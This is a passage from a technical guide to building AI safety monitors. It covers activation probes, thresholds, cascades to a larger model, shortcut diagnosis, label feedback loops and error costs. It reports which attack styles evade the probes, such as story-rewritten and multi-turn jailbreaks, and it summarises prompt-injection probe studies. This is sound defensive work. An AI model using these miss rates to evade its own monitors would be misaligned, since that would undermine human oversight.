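| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
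| Multi-turn | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| *Weighted error* | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.38 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, although they write that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long prompts. MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Windowed attention did much better than the attention probe on long prompts and flagged far fewer ordinary ones than MultiMax. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as windowed attention but cost 22 times as much.

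The researchers chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, which may explain some of MultiMax's false alarms on long ones. Separate thresholds for short and long inputs would be easy to try before changing the probe.

The multi-turn results, which matter most for conversations, are much weaker. Windowed attention missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The training set had only 41 such attacks among 3,175 prompts, so adding more might help. The false positive rates for multi-turn prompts are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test used only 61 harmless conversations. The difference between 3.3% and 11.5% would then be five conversations.

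The weighted error is also only a rough guide. It gives a weight of 50 to flags on ordinary prompts, 2 to flags on harmless cybersecurity prompts and 5 to missed attacks. Applying those weights to the table's rates doesn't reproduce the published averages, and it puts MultiMax slightly ahead of plain attention. The probes scored only complete inputs, so the study doesn't show whether they can find the harmful turn or stop a response partway through.

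### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe and a language model can make fewer errors together than either makes alone. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

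Using the probe and Flash together can produce a lower error than using either alone because they make different mistakes. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error again because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This made sense for their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. In live traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, a conversation with a median score is almost certainly harmless, so the language model would mostly review ordinary exchanges such as greetings and homework help. It is better to send conversations that score near the threshold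 for a flag.

In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe sends everything that scores above a single threshold to a larger classifier. The probe can raise far more false alarms than users would tolerate, because its flags don't block anything by themselves. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. If the larger classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the system produces about 90 correct flags and 500 false alarms, so about 1 flag in 7 is right.

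This depends on the larger classifier rarely making the same mistakes as the probe. If both learned the same topic shortcut, the larger classifier might flag 20% of the harmless conversations that the probe sends it, producing 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would then be correct. The team should measure the larger classifier's false positive rate on conversations that the probe has flagged, since its rate on random traffic could be far lower. The larger classifier also can't catch the five harmful conversations that the probe missed.

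### Finding the cause of an error

If a monitor still makes too many mistakes after the team has set the threshold properly, one of the assumptions behind its training has probably failed. The table lists the likely causes and how to confirm them.

| Cause | Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low witness rate | The flagged conversations are often harmful, but the flagged turns usually aren't | Count the harmful turns in 50 harmful-labelled conversations | Correct the scores and raise the threshold, train with maximum-style pooling, or label some turns by hand |
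| Harmful turns in harmless-labelled data | The monitor keeps missing one kind of harm, and some apparent false alarms turn out to be right | Read the highest-scoring turns in harmless-labelled conversations | Relabel or remove those conversations. If the policy requires $k$ violations, train on the $k$th-highest turn score |
| Topic shortcut | False alarms cluster in one subject, style or source | Compare the scores of harmless turns from harmful-labelled and harmless-labelled conversations | Add harmless conversations that match the harmful ones in subject, style and source |
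| Harm with no single harmful turn | Reviewers agree that a conversation is harmful but not on where, and the top-scoring turn changes after retraining | Ask two people separately to name the harmful turn | Train a classifier on whole conversations, or label the completing turn |
| Wrong account labels | Flags follow a language or a wave of sign-ups instead of harmful text | Read a sample of banned accounts for each ban reason | Keep only bans for content, and only the conversations that led to them |

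A low witness rate and a topic shortcut can both cause flags on harmless turns. Raising the threshold helps distinguish the two causes. If a low witness rate is the only problem, harmful turns still tend to score highest, so a larger share of the remaining flags is correct. If the classifier relies on a strong shortcut, harmless turns are among the highest-scoring, and a higher threshold may remove the flags on harmful turns first.

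Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show in full how they found and repaired a shortcut. They trained probes to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in the output of an agent's tools, such as an email it opens. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.97 in the usual test, but a simple classifier reached 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers about position and text length, without the text or the activations. Such a baseline is quick to train, and if it nearly matches the monitor, the test can't show that the monitor detects harm.

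The researchers then tested each attack's "clean twin", the same point in the same task without the hidden instruction. They also tested versions that replaced the instruction with a harmless notice in the same formatting. At a threshold of 0.5, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices across six language models. Adding examples of both to the training data, along with a few other changes, lowered these figures to 17% and 11%.

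Correcting each shortcut required its own kind of harmless example. When the researchers added only clean twins, the probes still flagged 89% of the notices, and when they added only notices, the probes still flagged 37% of the twins. The repair also worked only partly on new formats. In applications like those in the training data, the repaired probes flagged 49% of harmless notices in two formats whose harmless versions they hadn't seen in training.

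A strict threshold can hide a shortcut without removing it. Kale and Vishwanath also set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in applications the probes hadn't seen before. At those thresholds, the usual probes caught a median of 87% of successful attacks and the repaired ones caught 74%. A team with plenty of its own normal traffic may therefore gain more from choosing a better threshold than from retraining. But such a threshold depends on harmless look-alikes staying rare, so the false alarms will return if users start sending more of them.

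### When flagged conversations become training labels

A monitor also influences the data used to train the next monitor. Reviewers usually read only the conversations the current monitor flags, and their decisions become the new harmful labels. All other conversations may be labeled harmless.

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) describes the same problem in lending. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it uses those outcomes to train the model that chooses the next borrowers.

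Suppose a million conversations include 50 with open threats and 50 in which someone uses innocent-looking questions to track down another person. The monitor catches 45 of the threats and 5 of the tracking conversations. Labeling every unflagged conversation harmless would then mislabel 90% of the tracking conversations. A classifier trained on those labels will learn to give such conversations lower scores and may catch none of them.

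The team might not notice, because the test data have the same gap. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that new labelled cases usually go at random into the training or test data. In the example, the monitor had flagged all 50 conversations labelled harmful. Its measured recall is therefore 100%, although it missed half of the harmful conversations.

The loop is worse if the monitor supplies the labels as well as choosing what people read. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image-classification experiment that started with 50,000 images, too many of them of dogs, and added 5,000 each round. The model's bias towards predicting dogs grew more when the model had labelled a larger share of the new images. A reviewer who sees the monitor's score and tends to agree with it can have a similar effect, which is another reason to hide the score, as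 in an audit.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) studied document classifiers that companies retrain on user feedback, and found that ignoring feedback from users who tended to be unreliable improved later versions. A safety team can similarly ignore decisions from unreliable reviewers if it records who made each decision and has two people read some of the same conversations.

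Reviewing a random sample breaks the loop because every conversation can get a human label, whatever its score. But at realistic rates of harm, a simple random sample finds very little. The monitor in the example missed 50 harmful conversations in a million, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average.

Sampling some score ranges more heavily is more efficient. If half of the missed conversations are in the top-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic, reading 1,000 conversations from that group finds 2.5 missed ones on average. The team can also read 1,000 from the remaining 99%. These will seldom contain harm, but without them, a kind of harm that always scores near zero could never enter the training data. The team has to record each conversation's chance of selection so that it can weight the results, as in an audit, and should keep some of the sample for testing only.

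Even a few new labels can be useful for training. In tests, McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe trained on synthetic text by adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data it would face.

Blocking a response also prevents anyone from learning how it would have ended. The system could let the model finish a small random share of blocked responses without showing the user the result, and a reviewer could then judge the complete text.

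### What a mistake costs

Whether it is acceptable for only 1 flag in 200 to be right depends on what happens after a flag. Let $C_f$ be the cost of acting on a harmless case and $C_m$ the cost of not acting on a harmful one. If a case is harmful with probability $P$, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$P > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

When a score is used to block responses, a false alarm denies the user an answer and possibly the rest of the conversation. After a miss, the user has the harmful text, and reviewing the conversation later can't undo that. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, a company might consider one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, so it would block any response with a probability of harm above 0.1%. By that standard, even the monitor with 20,000 false alarms and 90 correct flags is worth using, though it would do far more harm than good if it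 were used to block mild insults.

Kramár and colleagues chose error weights that imply a similar judgement. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, their weights count one missed attack about as much as 1,000 false alarms. They give the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. In a million prompts, one more percentage point of false alarms means about 10,000 extra false alarms, while one more percentage point of misses means one extra missed attack, so the 10,000 false alarms together count ten times as much as the one missed attack.

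These choices have large effects. Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 reduced the share of ordinary short prompts that the windowed attention probe flagged from 0.7% to 0.2%. But it raised the share of short attacks the probe missed from 9% to 17%, and the share of attacks rewritten as stories that it missed from 42% to 70%.

**When a score ranks cases for review**, each false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. At five minutes each, 20,000 false alarms would take about 1,700 hours, so the number of reviewers usually limits how many cases the team can check. If they can read 1,000 conversations, the team gives them the 1,000 with the highest scores. Inflated probabilities from inherited labels don't affect this selection as long as the scores are in the right order. But if the classifier points to the wrong turn, the reviewer has to search the rest of the conversation. The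 most serious error is ranking a harmful conversation too low for anyone to read it.

**When a score counts towards a ban**, a false alarm can make someone lose their account, their work and any money they have paid. A company that considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as leaving a harmful account open for now should ban only when the probability of harm is above 90%. In the example, the average probability of harm after a single flag from the monitor is far below 90%.

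Requiring several flags helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose a company bans accounts after three flagged conversations, and a user has 100 harmless ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the chance of a ban is 32%. At 0.1%, it is about 0.015%. But for a chemistry teacher whose conversations each have a 30% chance of a flag, a ban is practically certain, and raising the limit from three flags to ten would barely help. A person who reads the flagged turns before the ban can see within minutes that the teacher was preparing lessons.
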